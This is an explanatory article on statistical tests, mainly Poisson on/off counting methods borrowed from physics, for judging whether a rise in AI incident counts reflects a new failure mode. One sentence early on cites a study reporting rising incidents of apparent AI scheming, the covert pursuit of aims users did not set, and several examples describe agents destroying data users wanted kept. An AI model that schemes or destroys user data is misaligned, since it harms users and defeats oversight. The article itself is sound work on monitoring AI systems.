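# Detecting a new failure mode from AI incident counts when the background rate is unknown

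## What a rise in incident counts could mean

An AI incident is an event in which a deployed AI system caused harm or nearly did. Public databases, regulators and researchers collect reports of these events, and when the totals rise, people tend to conclude that AI systems have become more dangerous or are failing in a new way. Particle physicists have a formal test for a similar inference. They count events of a chosen kind in a detector, estimate how many known processes would produce (the background), and announce a new particle when the count exceeds the background by more than chance could plausibly explain. The test allows for uncertainty in the background estimate. Whether it could also reveal a new kind of AI failure depends partly on the statistics and partly on what an incident count measures.

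Suppose an organisation counts one type of serious incident, such as AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) destroying data that their users wanted to keep. It recorded 24 of these incidents over the past year, an average of two a month. This month it recorded eight.

The eight could be luck, since rare events sometimes cluster by chance. People may have used agents more, so that the same risk per task produced more accidents. Victims or journalists may have reported a larger share of the accidents that happened. A failure that engineers already knew about may have become more frequent. Or the agents may have started failing in a new way. Rises of this size also occur in real data. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) reports 2.0 incidents a day of apparent AI scheming (covert pursuit of aims the user did not set) in the first month of its study period and 10.0 in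 the last.

### Incidents, reports and failure modes

When a count is based on reports, one famous accident can be mistaken for several accidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, separates incidents from reports, which are individual accounts of an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. A local newspaper describes the event and a regulator later investigates it, which makes two reports of one incident. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that official crash data in the United States may also include several reports of a single crash.

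Tallies also differ in how they treat near misses. Atherton and McGregor include an event if something outside the system averted the harm, as when a bank employee stops a transfer that a scammer using a cloned voice had persuaded the victim to make. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, they usually leave it out. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the definitions of the OECD and the EU's AI Act cover only harm that has occurred. They also list as an open question whether a recurring failure, or one model harming people across many separate deployments, is one incident or many. If a faulty update wiped the databases of eight customers this month, one tally-keeper would record eight incidents and another would record one.

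A failure mode is a recurring way of failing, and using the term requires a rule for deciding when two incidents belong together. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) say that two incidents share a failure mode if, and only if, the same specific mechanism would detect or prevent both. The mechanism must be a particular check or gate, so "be more careful" does not qualify. Its description must be precise enough that two engineers working from it would build equivalent mechanisms, and there must be some evidence that would show whether anyone had applied it.

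In the invented case, an agent at one company might delete a live database that it mistook for a test copy, and an agent at another might make the same mistake with a store of customer files. Requiring human approval before any deletion on a live system would prevent both, so they are one failure mode. That requirement would not stop a third agent from overwriting a week of work with an older version, so this failure belongs to a different mode. Li and colleagues similarly suggest calling a failure new if existing mitigations would not address it.

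The chance of finding a new failure mode depends heavily on how narrowly the rule defines each category. Li and colleagues started from 1,033 coding sessions that looked like failures, had a language model describe what went wrong in each, and clustered the descriptions into 538 categories, an average of fewer than two sessions per category. With categories this narrow, new failure modes turn up constantly, and finding one among this month's eight incidents would be unremarkable. The test should therefore be whether a new mode accounts for most of the six extra incidents.

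### Three factors in every count

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, observe that a raw count mixes together how much people use AI systems, how often that use does harm, and how often anyone records the harm. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, separate the same three factors. Written as a product:

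expected count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could occur, such as miles driven, conversations or tool calls. Reporting probability is the chance that an incident enters the count. The background rate is the count expected per period from causes already present. It is the product of exposure, the number of incidents those causes produce per unit of exposure, and reporting probability, so it changes when any of the three does.

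This invented example shows how little we can learn from the total. Suppose agents perform a million tasks a month, ten tasks in every million end in serious data loss, and one in five of those losses is counted. The expected count is two a month. Each of the changes below raises it to eight.

| What changed | Tasks per month | Losses per million tasks | Share reported | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
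| Nothing | 1 million | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| More use | 4 million | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| More reporting | 1 million | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| A known failure becomes more frequent | 1 million | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| A new failure mode appears | 1 million | 10 old, 30 new | 20% | 8 |
| Use, harm per task and reporting each rise by 59% | 1.59 million | 15.9 | 32% | 8 |

The last row is probably the one to worry about in practice. It would not be surprising if use of a popular AI product grew by 59% and press interest in its accidents grew with it. Because the factors multiply, three moderate increases produce a fourfold rise in the incident count.

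Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. To estimate the actual numbers, they took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, along with its figures on how often its models answered such users badly, and extended both to all chatbots. They estimated that conversations in which people sought this support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and that the harmful ones rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The estimated share that were harmful therefore fell from about 60% to about a third, while the database entries rose sixfold.

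The two sets of figures are consistent only if recording also changed. Exposure tripled and harm per conversation fell to 0.56 of its old level, so a sixfold rise in entries requires about 3.6 times as many entries per harmful conversation. Part of that increase comes from the types of entry counted, because only six of the twelve for 2025 concerned individual people and the rest were safety tests and general accounts of a problem. Individual cases alone rose from two to six, which implies 1.8 times as many entries per harmful conversation.

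These estimates are uncertain because they extrapolate from one company's figures to a whole industry. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the effect of their uncertainties, falling harm per use with growing exposure got 59% of the weight, rising harm per use got 10%, and the rest supported no classification. The better guess is still that chatbots were becoming less dangerous per conversation, though someone who had looked only at the entries would have inferred the opposite.

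Exposure can also be hard to measure. Cars have odometers, but for deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate exposure from the number of users who had bookmarked the main deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, discounted with age. Lin and colleagues note that the kind of use also matters, since a system that moves into harder conditions has more opportunities to fail even if it covers the same number of miles.

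### How much chance can explain

Before anyone looks for a cause, there is the possibility that nothing changed. The standard description of events that happen at random is the Poisson distribution, named after the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson. It applies when events occur independently of one another, at a constant average rate, and one at a time. If the average is λ per month, the probability of exactly k events in a month is

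P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. One number, λ, fixes everything, including the spread. The variance (the average squared distance of the monthly counts from their mean) equals λ itself, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of a typical departure, is its square root. An average of two incidents a month comes with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

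So monthly counts vary considerably even when the underlying rate is constant. At a rate of two incidents a month, 14% of months have none, 54% have one or two, and about 5% have five or more. Nearly half of all years contain at least one month with five or more, which an observer might mistake for a trend.

Eight is a different matter. Statisticians measure how surprising a count is with a p-value: the probability of a result at least this extreme if only background is present. For eight or more incidents at a known rate of two, it is about 0.0011, or one month in every 76 years. (Here the rate is not known but estimated from 24 incidents, and allowing for that weakens the evidence somewhat.)

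Physicists usually convert the p-value to a number of standard deviations on a normal (bell) curve, which they call Z or "sigma". *Statistics* (2026), a chapter of the Particle Data Group's reference review of particle physics, defines it as Z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where Φ gives the share of the curve's area below a given point. A p-value of 0.5 corresponds to Z = 0, 0.00135 to Z = 3, and 0.000000287 to Z = 5, the level at which particle physicists often call a result a discovery. Observing eight incidents against a known background of two expected incidents gives a Z just above 3.

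The p-value of 0.0011 is calculated by assuming that only background is present, so it cannot also be the probability that this assumption is true and the eight incidents were a fluke. *The ASA Statement on p-Values: Context, Process, and Purpose*, the American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance, warns against interpreting a p-value this way.

Suppose a monitoring team tracks many categories of incident, each averaging two a month. Over the years it examines 10,000 monthly counts in which the true rate had not changed and five in which it had jumped to eight. If a count of eight or more triggers an alarm, chance alone will produce about eleven alarms among the 10,000, and the five real jumps will produce about three. Roughly four in five alarms are then false, even though each has a p-value of 0.0011 or less. As the Particle Data Group's chapter also says, how strongly to believe in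 a new cause depends on how plausible it was beforehand, how many places one looked, and how much confidence the background model deserves.

### Two assumptions

That last condition matters most for AI incidents. According to the Association, a small p-value may be evidence against the hypothesis being tested or against the assumptions behind the calculation. The Poisson calculation makes two assumptions that matter here.

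One assumption is that incidents are independent, so that one doesn't make another more or less likely. Deployed AI systems can violate this assumption because thousands of users may run the same model and receive the same update on the same day. If data losses always arrived in batches of four, with one batch every two months on average, the long-run rate would still be two losses a month. But eight losses in a month would require only two batches, and the chance of two or more batches in a month is about 9%, roughly 80 times the Poisson probability of eight or more independent losses.

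The other assumption is a stable background, meaning that the past year's rate is a fair guide to what to expect this month if nothing new has happened. If use grew by half, the expected count would be three, and the probability of eight or more incidents would rise from 0.0011 to 0.012. If use doubled, the probability would be 0.05, so a count that high would occur about one month in twenty without a new failure mode. An analyst who has measured exposure can correct for its growth. Changes in reporting are harder to correct for because unreported incidents leave no record to compare against.

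### A higher rate and a new cause

If both assumptions hold, a tiny p-value rules out the possibility that incidents still arrive at the old rate. But a known failure that has become four times as frequent would give the same result as a new one. In particle physics, a sufficiently clear excess is better evidence of something new, because the background is a model of the known processes. An average of last year's incidents only records how often the known failures occurred then, and gives no reason to expect that rate to hold now. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their framework, which compares harm and exposure between two periods, will not identify new mechanisms of harm.

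Finding the mechanism requires investigating the cases. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes one such investigation, which followed user complaints that the company's coding agent had got worse. The complaints were mostly not incidents in the sense used here, but they posed the same problem of inference. In early March, Anthropic's engineers struggled to distinguish them from ordinary variation in feedback, and internal tests did not at first reproduce the decline. The engineers eventually traced it to three separate changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. An update on March 26 contained a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour. An instruction added on April 16 to keep answers short reduced the quality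 of the model's code.

The three changes reached different users on different dates, and together they looked like one broad, patchy decline. Each needed its own fix, so by the test of Li and colleagues they were three failure modes. Even a steep rise in complaints could not have shown whether there was one cause or three.

A new failure mode can also appear without raising the count. If an update fixes an old failure and introduces a new one that is equally frequent, the count stays at two a month, and no test on the total will detect the new one.

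## Theory: the Poisson counting test with an unknown background

In the invented example, eight serious data losses in a month gave a p-value of 0.0011, assuming a background rate of exactly two a month. But that rate is an estimate based on 24 incidents over the past year. A true rate of 1.6 or 2.5 a month could easily have produced the same total, and if the true rate is 2.5, a month with eight losses is less surprising. The background rate is a nuisance parameter, an unknown quantity that the test has to allow for even though it is not itself of interest.

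Gamma-ray astronomers have this problem whenever they look for a faint source. They point a telescope at the suspected source and count photons, some of which are background, then do the same for a nearby patch of sky with no source. They call these the "on" and "off" measurements. Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker (2007), in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, point out an exact analogue in particle physics, where the off count comes from collisions just outside the range where a new particle would show up. For AI incidents, the on period could be this month and the off period the year before it.

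The model has two lines:

n_on follows a Poisson distribution with mean s + b

n_off follows a Poisson distribution with mean τb

Let b be the expected number of background incidents in the on period, and s (the "signal") the expected number of extra incidents from something new. The exposure ratio τ is the expected off count divided by the expected on count if nothing new has happened. With twelve months of baseline, one month under test and no change in use or reporting, τ is 12. The natural estimate of b is n_off/τ, here 24/12 = 2. The null hypothesis is s = 0.

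### The exact test

There is a way to test this without knowing b at all. Write μ_on and μ_off for the two means. Because the two counts are independent, the probability of seeing both is the product of two Poisson probabilities:

P(n_on, n_off) = [μ_onⁿ_on e^(−μ_on) / n_on!] × [μ_offⁿ_off e^(−μ_off) / n_off!]

The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the total n_tot = n_on + n_off has mean μ_on + μ_off. Dividing the product above by the probability of that total leaves the probability that the total splits in the observed way:

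P(n_on given n_tot) = [n_tot! / (n_on! n_off!)] × ρⁿ_on × (1 − ρ)ⁿ_off, where ρ = μ_on / (μ_on + μ_off)

This is a binomial distribution, the same one that describes the number of heads in n_tot tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. If s = 0, then μ_on = b and μ_off = τb, so

ρ = b / (b + τb) = 1 / (1 + τ)

The unknown b has cancelled. The total count helps estimate the background rate, but only the split between the periods is evidence about whether the rate changed.

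In the example there are 32 incidents over 13 months. If nothing changed, each incident was independently and equally likely to fall in any of the 13 months. The p-value is the probability that eight or more of the 32 would fall in this month, which is 0.0024, or Z = 2.8. This is roughly double the p-value of 0.0011 obtained by treating the background as known exactly.

J. Przyborowski and H. Wilenski published this test in the journal *Biometrika* in 1940, and the statistics guide *Poisson Probability* lists it as the original test for comparing two counts. Physicists and astronomers largely overlooked it. Cousins and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers in their fields that applied it to the on/off problem, one of them by a member of their own team. They also proved that an analyst gets the same p-value as the binomial test by starting with no preference among values of b, updating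 on the off count, and averaging the Poisson p-value over the values of b that remain plausible.

The exact test is somewhat cautious because counts are whole numbers. With a total of 32, eight incidents in the on month give p = 0.0024 and nine give 0.0005. An analyst who requires three sigma (p below 0.00135) therefore needs nine, which makes the false alarm rate at that total 0.05% rather than 0.135%. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, developed an alternative that detects real differences more often and seldom exceeds its stated rate of false alarms.

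### The Li and Ma formula

Astronomers more often use a formula from Li and Ma's *Analysis Methods for Results in Gamma-Ray Astronomy* (1983). It comes from comparing how well two explanations fit the counts, as measured by their likelihoods. An explanation's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data.

If s can take any value, the best fit is b = 2 and s = 6, which matches both counts exactly. If s must be zero, the best fit spreads the 32 incidents evenly over 13 months, so b = 32/13 = 2.46, and the expected counts are 2.46 and 29.5. The observed counts are about 85 times as probable under the first fit as under the second. Statisticians call this a profile likelihood ratio because they set the nuisance parameter, b, to its best-fitting value for each value of s.

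A theorem published by the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1938 turns the ratio into a significance. In large samples with no signal, twice the natural logarithm of the ratio behaves like the square of a standard normal variable, so its square root is Z. Here that is √(2 ln 85), or 3.0. Written out for any counts, the formula is

Z = √2 × [n_on ln(n_on(1 + τ) / n_tot) + n_off ln(n_off(1 + τ) / (n_tot τ))]^½

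Li and Ma wrote the formula with α, which equals 1/τ. They advised using it only when both counts are above about ten. The example has a count of eight, which helps explain why the result is a little more optimistic than the exact 2.8. Rolke (2015), in *A Comparison of Limit Setting Methods for the On-Off Problem*, notes that Wilks's conditions fail when the hypothesis is zero signal and signals cannot be negative, since zero is then at the edge of the permitted range. The approximation still works well in practice. Heinrich (2022), in *Learning Optimal Test Statistics in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, cites Abraham Wald's proof that in large samples the method has the best average chance of detecting a real effect.

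The table applies both methods to a month with eight incidents. The last two rows anticipate the effect of growing use.

| Baseline | n_off | τ | Exact p | Exact Z | Li and Ma Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate known to be exactly 2 | – | – | 0.0011 | 3.1 | – |
| Twelve months | 24 | 12 | 0.0024 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Three months | 6 | 3 | 0.010 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Twelve months, use grew 5% a month | 24 | 8.9 | 0.013 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
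| Twelve months, use doubled this month | 24 | 6 | 0.076 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Shortening the baseline from a year to a quarter makes the p-value four times as large, although the estimated rate is still two incidents a month. Lengthening it to four years at the same average, or 96 incidents, has less effect. It lowers p to 0.0014, close to the value for a known rate, but few people would want to use four-year-old incidents as a baseline for AI agents.

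Cruder formulas can greatly overstate significance. Dividing the excess by the square root of the estimated background gives 6/√2 = 4.2 in the example, well above the exact 2.8. Cousins and colleagues worked through a test case with 200 on events and an expected background of 100, estimated from only ten off events with τ = 0.1. Treating the background as known gives Z = 8.8, while the exact test gives 2.2. Li and Ma had also found that observers in their field often overstated the significance of their results by leaving out a source of random variation.

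A significance is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. In the example, Rolke's version of the likelihood method gives a 95% confidence interval for s of about 1.6 to 12.9 extra incidents a month. So an organisation that believed the rise was real would still not know whether the new problem was minor or severe.

### How large a rise the test can detect

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change. With 24 incidents in the baseline year, a month must have at least nine incidents to reach three sigma on the exact test, and at least fifteen to reach five. The true rate must be about 8.7 a month for an even chance of seeing nine or more. A new failure mode must add about 6.7 incidents a month, more than three times the background of two a month, to have an even chance of reaching three sigma in its first month. For a 90% chance, it must add eleven. To reach five sigma,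 it must add 12.7 a month for an even chance and 18.1 for a 90% chance.

Smaller problems would usually go undetected at first. For example, a new failure mode that doubled the rate to four incidents a month would have about a 2% chance of exceeding three sigma in its first month.

Better knowledge of the background would help only modestly. Vianello (2017), in *Significance of an excess in a counting experiment*, simulated a background known to be exactly two events. For an even chance of reaching five sigma, a signal had to add 10.7 events, compared with 12.7 when the background is not known exactly. It had to add 15.8 events for a 90% chance and 20.8 for a 99% chance. Most of the difficulty comes from chance variation in the month under test, which better baseline data cannot remove.

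Waiting does help. If incidents kept arriving at eight a month, the Li and Ma formula would typically give about 4.0 after two months, 4.6 after three and 5.1 after four. (The analyst should choose the length of the on period in advance. Checking again each month gives chance more opportunities to produce an alarm, one form of the trials factor that the next section takes up.)

If the incident rate doubles, waiting longer can raise the significance only so far. After a full year at four incidents a month, the typical result would be 48 incidents against 24 in the baseline, with τ = 1, which gives Z = 2.9. If the on period continued indefinitely, Z would level off near 3.8, because the new rate would be known almost perfectly but the estimate of the old rate would still be based on 24 incidents. To detect a doubling at five sigma, the organisation would need a larger baseline, which it cannot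 collect after the rate has changed.

Because incident counts are whole numbers, the test's power also changes in jumps. Against a known background of 2.0 incidents a month, eight incidents pass three sigma, but against 2.1 it takes nine. Bhattiprolu, Martin and Wells (2020) show in *Criteria for projected discovery and exclusion sensitivities of counting experiments* that this produces a sawtooth in the median significance a planned experiment would obtain, which is the usual measure of its power. On that measure, an experiment can look worse after collecting more data. They recommend smoother measures, such as the average significance. An organisation comparing two monitoring schemes should not read much into a small difference in power between them.

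### A type of incident never seen before

Suppose the off period contains no incidents of the type in question. Every incident is then in the on period, and the binomial formula reduces to

p = (1 / (1 + τ))ⁿ_on

After twelve months without incidents, one incident in the next month gives p = 1/13, or 0.077. Two incidents give 0.006, and three give 0.0005, a Z of 3.3. Six would pass five sigma. A few incidents can be strong evidence when there were none before, which makes narrowly defined categories attractive for detecting new failure modes.

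Twelve empty months are quite compatible with a true rate of one incident every year or two, so they don't show that the background is zero. Bhattiprolu and colleagues show that assuming a background of exactly zero gives a single event infinite significance. With the same flat prior on the background rate that Cousins and colleagues considered, Bhattiprolu and colleagues put the expected background at (n_off + 1)/τ, which is one-twelfth of an incident per month after twelve empty months. The Li and Ma formula is also unsafe here, because for three incidents it gives Z = 3.9, equivalent to a p-value about ten times too small.

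The formula's result is reliable only if the earlier months were really empty. If the organisation had no category for agents deleting backups until this month, the absence of such incidents from its records may mean only that nobody was recording them. In that case, the reporting probability in the off period was close to zero, and so was τ. The p-value of 0.0005 also applies only if the analyst defined the category before reading the three reports, because almost any three incidents have something in common that no earlier incident shared.

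### Why the exposure ratio matters so much

Most incidents probably go unreported, but under-reporting alone does not invalidate the exact test. If the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and each incident is reported independently with the same probability r, then the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution with mean rμ. Statisticians call this random selection of events thinning.

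The proof follows from the derivation of the exact test, which showed that two independent Poisson counts are equivalent to one Poisson total that splits binomially. If the total number of incidents is Poisson with mean μ, and each incident is reported independently with probability r, then the numbers of reported and unreported incidents are independent Poisson counts with means rμ and (1 − r)μ.

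Of the three factors that make up an expected count, harm per unit of exposure is the same in both periods if nothing new has happened, so it cancels from their ratio:

τ = (off exposure × off reporting probability) / (on exposure × on reporting probability)

The analyst needs to know whether the reporting probability changed, but not its value. If one in five data losses were recorded throughout, τ is still 12 and the p-value is still valid.

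Under-reporting reduces the test's power. If the 8 and 24 recorded losses stood for 40 and 120 actual ones, complete records would have given a Z of about 6.7 instead of 3.0. In *Significance in gamma-ray astronomy*, the Li and Ma significance grows with the square root of the background count when τ and the proportional rise stay the same, so five times as many incidents multiply it by √5, or about 2.2.

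The test accounts for changes in exposure in the same way. *Testing time variability of gamma-ray flux* (2013) shows that you can test whether one rate exceeds another by more than a known factor β by multiplying α by β, which is the same as dividing τ by β. If use doubled this month, β is 2, τ falls from 12 to 6, and p rises from 0.0024 to 0.076. Exposure can also vary within a period. If use instead grew by 5% a month, the twelve baseline months together had 8.9 times as much use as this month, so τ is 8.9 and p is 0.013.

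Doubling the reporting probability would also halve τ. If use and reporting both doubled, τ would be 3. The expected count for this month would then be 24/3 = 8, so there would be no excess.

Thinning also requires that each incident reach the records independently of the others. If one well-publicised accident leads journalists to search for similar cases, reports will cluster even if the incidents did not. The binomial test does not correct for this, or for incidents that themselves occur in batches.

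### When the exposure ratio is uncertain

So far we have treated τ as known exactly, as Cousins, Rolke, Bhattiprolu and their colleagues do in their analyses. This is often reasonable for a telescope, because observing time is measured with a clock and the remaining imbalance between on and off regions can be small. Spengler (2015), in *Significance in Gamma Ray Astronomy with Systematic Errors*, gives about 3% as typical at one observatory. Someone counting AI incidents may have to guess how much use and press attention grew, so an error of 50% in τ would not be surprising.

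As a quick check, Vianello suggests recalculating the significance with the expected background raised by the largest plausible error. If the background this month could be 50% higher than the baseline implies, τ falls from 12 to 8, and the p-value in the example rises to 0.021. The calculation is the same whether the error comes from the background or from the efficiency of the detector, which is the astronomical counterpart of reporting probability.

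The alternative is to treat the error as random with a known typical size. In one of Vianello's simulated examples, a gamma-ray burst has a significance of 5.7 sigma when the exposure ratio is exact and 4.9 sigma when the background has a typical error of 10%. In another, a faint source in an image starts at 6.6 sigma. Using a background measurement with ten times as many events, but a 15% error from changes over time, lowers this to 3.0 sigma, so the extra events do not make up for the worse match. The error would have to be reduced to 6% to keep this source above five sigma.

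Spengler worked out when the ordinary Li and Ma formula is still safe. In terms of τ, the relative error must be no more than about

0.1 × √((1 + τ) / n_off)

For τ = 12 and 24 off incidents, the limit is 7%. This is only a rough guide for such a small baseline, because Spengler checked the rule by simulation with at least 100 off events on average. With 2,400 off incidents, the limit falls to 0.7%. The requirement becomes stricter as data accumulate because chance variation shrinks relative to the counts, but the error in τ does not.

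For larger errors, there is a ceiling on the significance that any number of incidents can provide. Spengler's modified formula shows where it comes from:

Z² = (Li and Ma Z at an adjusted τ)² + (size of the adjustment in standard deviations)²

The adjusted τ is the value that best fits the data if there is no signal. When there are few incidents, a modest adjustment is usually enough because chance can account for the rest of the rise. When there are many, chance can account for almost none of the rise, so the best fit moves to the value of τ that would explain all of it. The first term then nearly vanishes, leaving the number of standard deviations by which the analyst would have to be wrong about τ.

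Spengler used a normal distribution for the error and limited it to about 15%, since a wider one would allow impossible negative values. For the larger errors likely with AI incidents, it is more natural to suppose that τ is uncertain by a factor. If u is that factor for one standard deviation, then u = 1.5 and an estimate of 12 mean that τ has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 8 and 18. The logarithm of τ has a standard deviation of ln u, and explaining a rise by a factor R requires an error of ln R. So

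maximum Z ≈ ln R / ln u

For a fourfold rise with u = 1.5, the ceiling is 1.386/0.405 = 3.4. The next table shows how quickly the significance approaches this ceiling as the counts grow in proportion.

| n_on and n_off, with τ estimated at 12 | τ exact | u = 1.2 | u = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 24 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 80 and 240 | 9.4 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| 800 and 2,400 | 29.8 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| Ceiling | none | 7.6 | 3.4 |

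With u = 1.5, going from 8 incidents to 80 adds one unit of Z, and going from 80 to 800 adds almost nothing. At that point, measuring usage and reporting rates helps more than collecting more incidents. Even with unlimited data, the organisation would need to know τ to within a factor of 1.32 to claim five sigma for a fourfold rise, and to within a factor of 1.15 for a doubling. With u = 1.5, Z for a doubling cannot exceed 1.7, which is barely worth reporting.

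Even these ceilings depend on the assumed shape of the error distribution. Someone who calls a Z of 3.4 strong evidence assumes that errors in τ of more than three standard deviations almost never happen, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that about an estimate of press attention.

Combining many comparisons can reduce the problem if the errors are independent, because overestimates and underestimates then partly cancel. Dickinson and Conrad (2012), in *Handling Systematic Uncertainties and Combined Source Analyses for Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*, studied what happens if astronomers add up the counts from many targets and ignore the errors in α. The combined significance comes out too high, and when the errors lean in one direction, the overstatement grows with every target added. Dickinson had already found this effect in real data, where two collections of 37 and 44 candidate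 sources gave suspiciously high combined results. A scatter of up to about 10% in α from target to target could explain those results without any real source.

Their remedy is to give each target its own likelihood, including its own uncertain α, and multiply the likelihoods together. An organisation could do the same with incident counts from several AI products, but it would still have to check whether the products share errors. If press interest in AI accidents rose everywhere at once, the estimate of τ would be wrong in the same direction for every product, and averaging over more products would not reduce that error.

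### No baseline at all

Sometimes there is no off period, as when a company launches the first product of its kind and hears of eight serious incidents in the first month. Then τ is zero and ρ is 1/(1 + 0) = 1. Every incident must fall in the on period, so the p-value is 1 whatever the count. Eight incidents may justify withdrawing the product, but without a measurement of the background, we can't tell from the count alone whether they exceed it.

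The analyst then has to get the background from somewhere else, such as a model. Vianello gives a formula for the case where the estimate b of the expected background has a normally distributed error. Suppose pre-launch tests, scaled up to expected use, had predicted two incidents in the first month, with a standard error of one. Eight incidents would then give Z = 2.5.

Even that is overstated by a rule of thumb from Cousins and colleagues, under which a significance becomes unreliable once it exceeds 1/f, where f is the relative error in the background. Here f is one-half, so the limit is 2. Beyond it, the calculation relies on values in the normal curve's upper tail so far above the mean that values equally far below it would be negative numbers of incidents. A five-sigma claim would need a background prediction accurate to better than 20%, and that prediction would have to cover how often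 people report incidents as well as how often the product fails.

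## Simulations and physics experience: how far the test can be trusted

An analyst who raises the alarm at three sigma expects a false alarm in 0.135% of the months in which nothing has changed. A formula that only approximates the p-value may produce more or fewer. The analyst can check by choosing a true background rate, calculating how often each pair of counts would occur, and adding up the probabilities of the pairs that would raise the alarm. Cousins and colleagues did this for three methods over a grid of background rates and exposure ratios, and used simulation as a check.

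### False alarm rates of three methods

The exact binomial test never gave more false alarms than its stated rate, as its derivation guarantees, and at low counts it gave far fewer. The Li and Ma formula came close to the stated rate over much of the grid. Where it overstated the evidence, the error was at most about half a unit of Z.

The remaining method, popular in particle physics, is a hybrid of two schools of statistics. Like a Bayesian method, it assigns probabilities to the unknown background, using a normal curve. It then averages the ordinary Poisson p-value over that curve. When τ was very small, the hybrid overstated Z by as much as two units. The physicist Kyle Cranmer had already warned of this problem. With a true background of 100 events and equal exposure in both periods, results that the hybrid rated at five sigma or more occurred as often as 4.2-sigma results should, which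 is nearly 50 times too often. Under the same conditions, a five-sigma result from the Li and Ma formula corresponded to a true significance of 4.99 sigma.

The error comes from the normal curve. If the off count happens to come out low, the true background may be well above the estimate, and a normal curve gives this possibility too little weight. Cousins and colleagues compared the methods on a range of test cases, including these:

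| n_on | n_off | τ | Exact Z | Li and Ma Z | Hybrid Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 1.66 | 1.95 | 1.88 |
| 50 | 55 | 2 | 2.93 | 3.02 | 3.08 |
| 67 | 15 | 0.5 | 2.89 | 3.04 | 3.44 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.38 | 2.90 |
| 523 | 2,327 | 5.99 | 5.93 | 5.95 | 5.93 |

Monthly incident counts of 0 to 20 fall in the low-count corner of the grid, where the exact test is too conservative. For the invented organisation, with a true background of two incidents a month and a one-year baseline, the same calculation shows that the exact test gives a false alarm at three sigma in about 0.07% of months, half the stated rate, and the Li and Ma formula in about 0.12%. For a rarer incident that occurs about once every seven months, the rates are 0.01% for the exact test and 0.18% for the formula. The formula is a reasonable choice for the common categories, and the exact test is safer for the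 rare ones. The hybrid would be most misleading when the baseline is shorter than the period under test, as when a company compares one month of records from before an update with the year after.

The false alarm rate depends on the true background, so an analyst who doesn't know the background has to check the rate at a range of possible values. Interpolating between those values can be difficult. Al Kadhim and Prosper (2024), in *Modeling Sampling Distributions of Test Statistics with Autograd*, trained a neural network on ten million simulated examples of the on/off problem. The network still approximated the distribution of the likelihood ratio poorly, because whole-number counts make that distribution jagged.

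All these calculations assume that events are independent and that τ is correct. Cousins and colleagues warn that a five-sigma probability can be extremely sensitive to the analyst's assumptions.

### The probability that nothing changed

To find the probability that only background is present, which a p-value does not give, an analyst needs a prior, meaning a statement of how plausible each possibility was before the counts came in. Ahnen (2015), in *On the On-Off Problem*, gives a formula for the odds of background alone against background plus signal, using only n_on, n_off and the exposure ratio. (Ahnen first published the method in 2014, under the name Knoetig.)

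The formula depends on three assumptions. The first is that, before seeing the data, a signal is as likely as no signal. The second is that the background and signal rates follow the Jeffreys prior, a standard "uninformative" prior. This prior does not add up to 1, so the odds contain an arbitrary constant. Ahnen sets that constant with the third assumption, that zero counts in both periods would leave the odds even.

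Casadei (2014), in *Objective Bayesian analysis of "on/off" measurements*, objects to this last assumption because observing zero incidents is different from not observing at all. A year and a month without an incident would be some evidence that no new failure mode exists. Casadei also notes that Jeffreys priors behave badly when there is more than one unknown. His method places a prior on the signal strength and estimates it directly, with a p-value as a check, so it never assigns a probability to the hypothesis that there is only background. Ahnen acknowledges that statisticians have no generally agreed way to test hypotheses with uninformative priors.

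For a strong signal, the choice of method hardly matters. One gamma-ray burst produced 15 photons in the on period and 19 in an off period with about 16 times the exposure. Ahnen's method puts it at 6.11 sigma, Casadei's at 6.26 and the Li and Ma formula at 6.36. The prior matters much more when the evidence is weaker. For the month with eight data losses, Ahnen's formula gives odds of 0.0069 to 1 for background alone. An analyst can replace the even starting odds with others:

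| Probability of a real rise before seeing the count | Probability of background alone afterwards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 87% |

The p-value is 0.0024 in every row. An organisation that has just changed the agents' deletion tool might reasonably start from a row near the top of the table, while a row nearer the bottom suits one that changed nothing.

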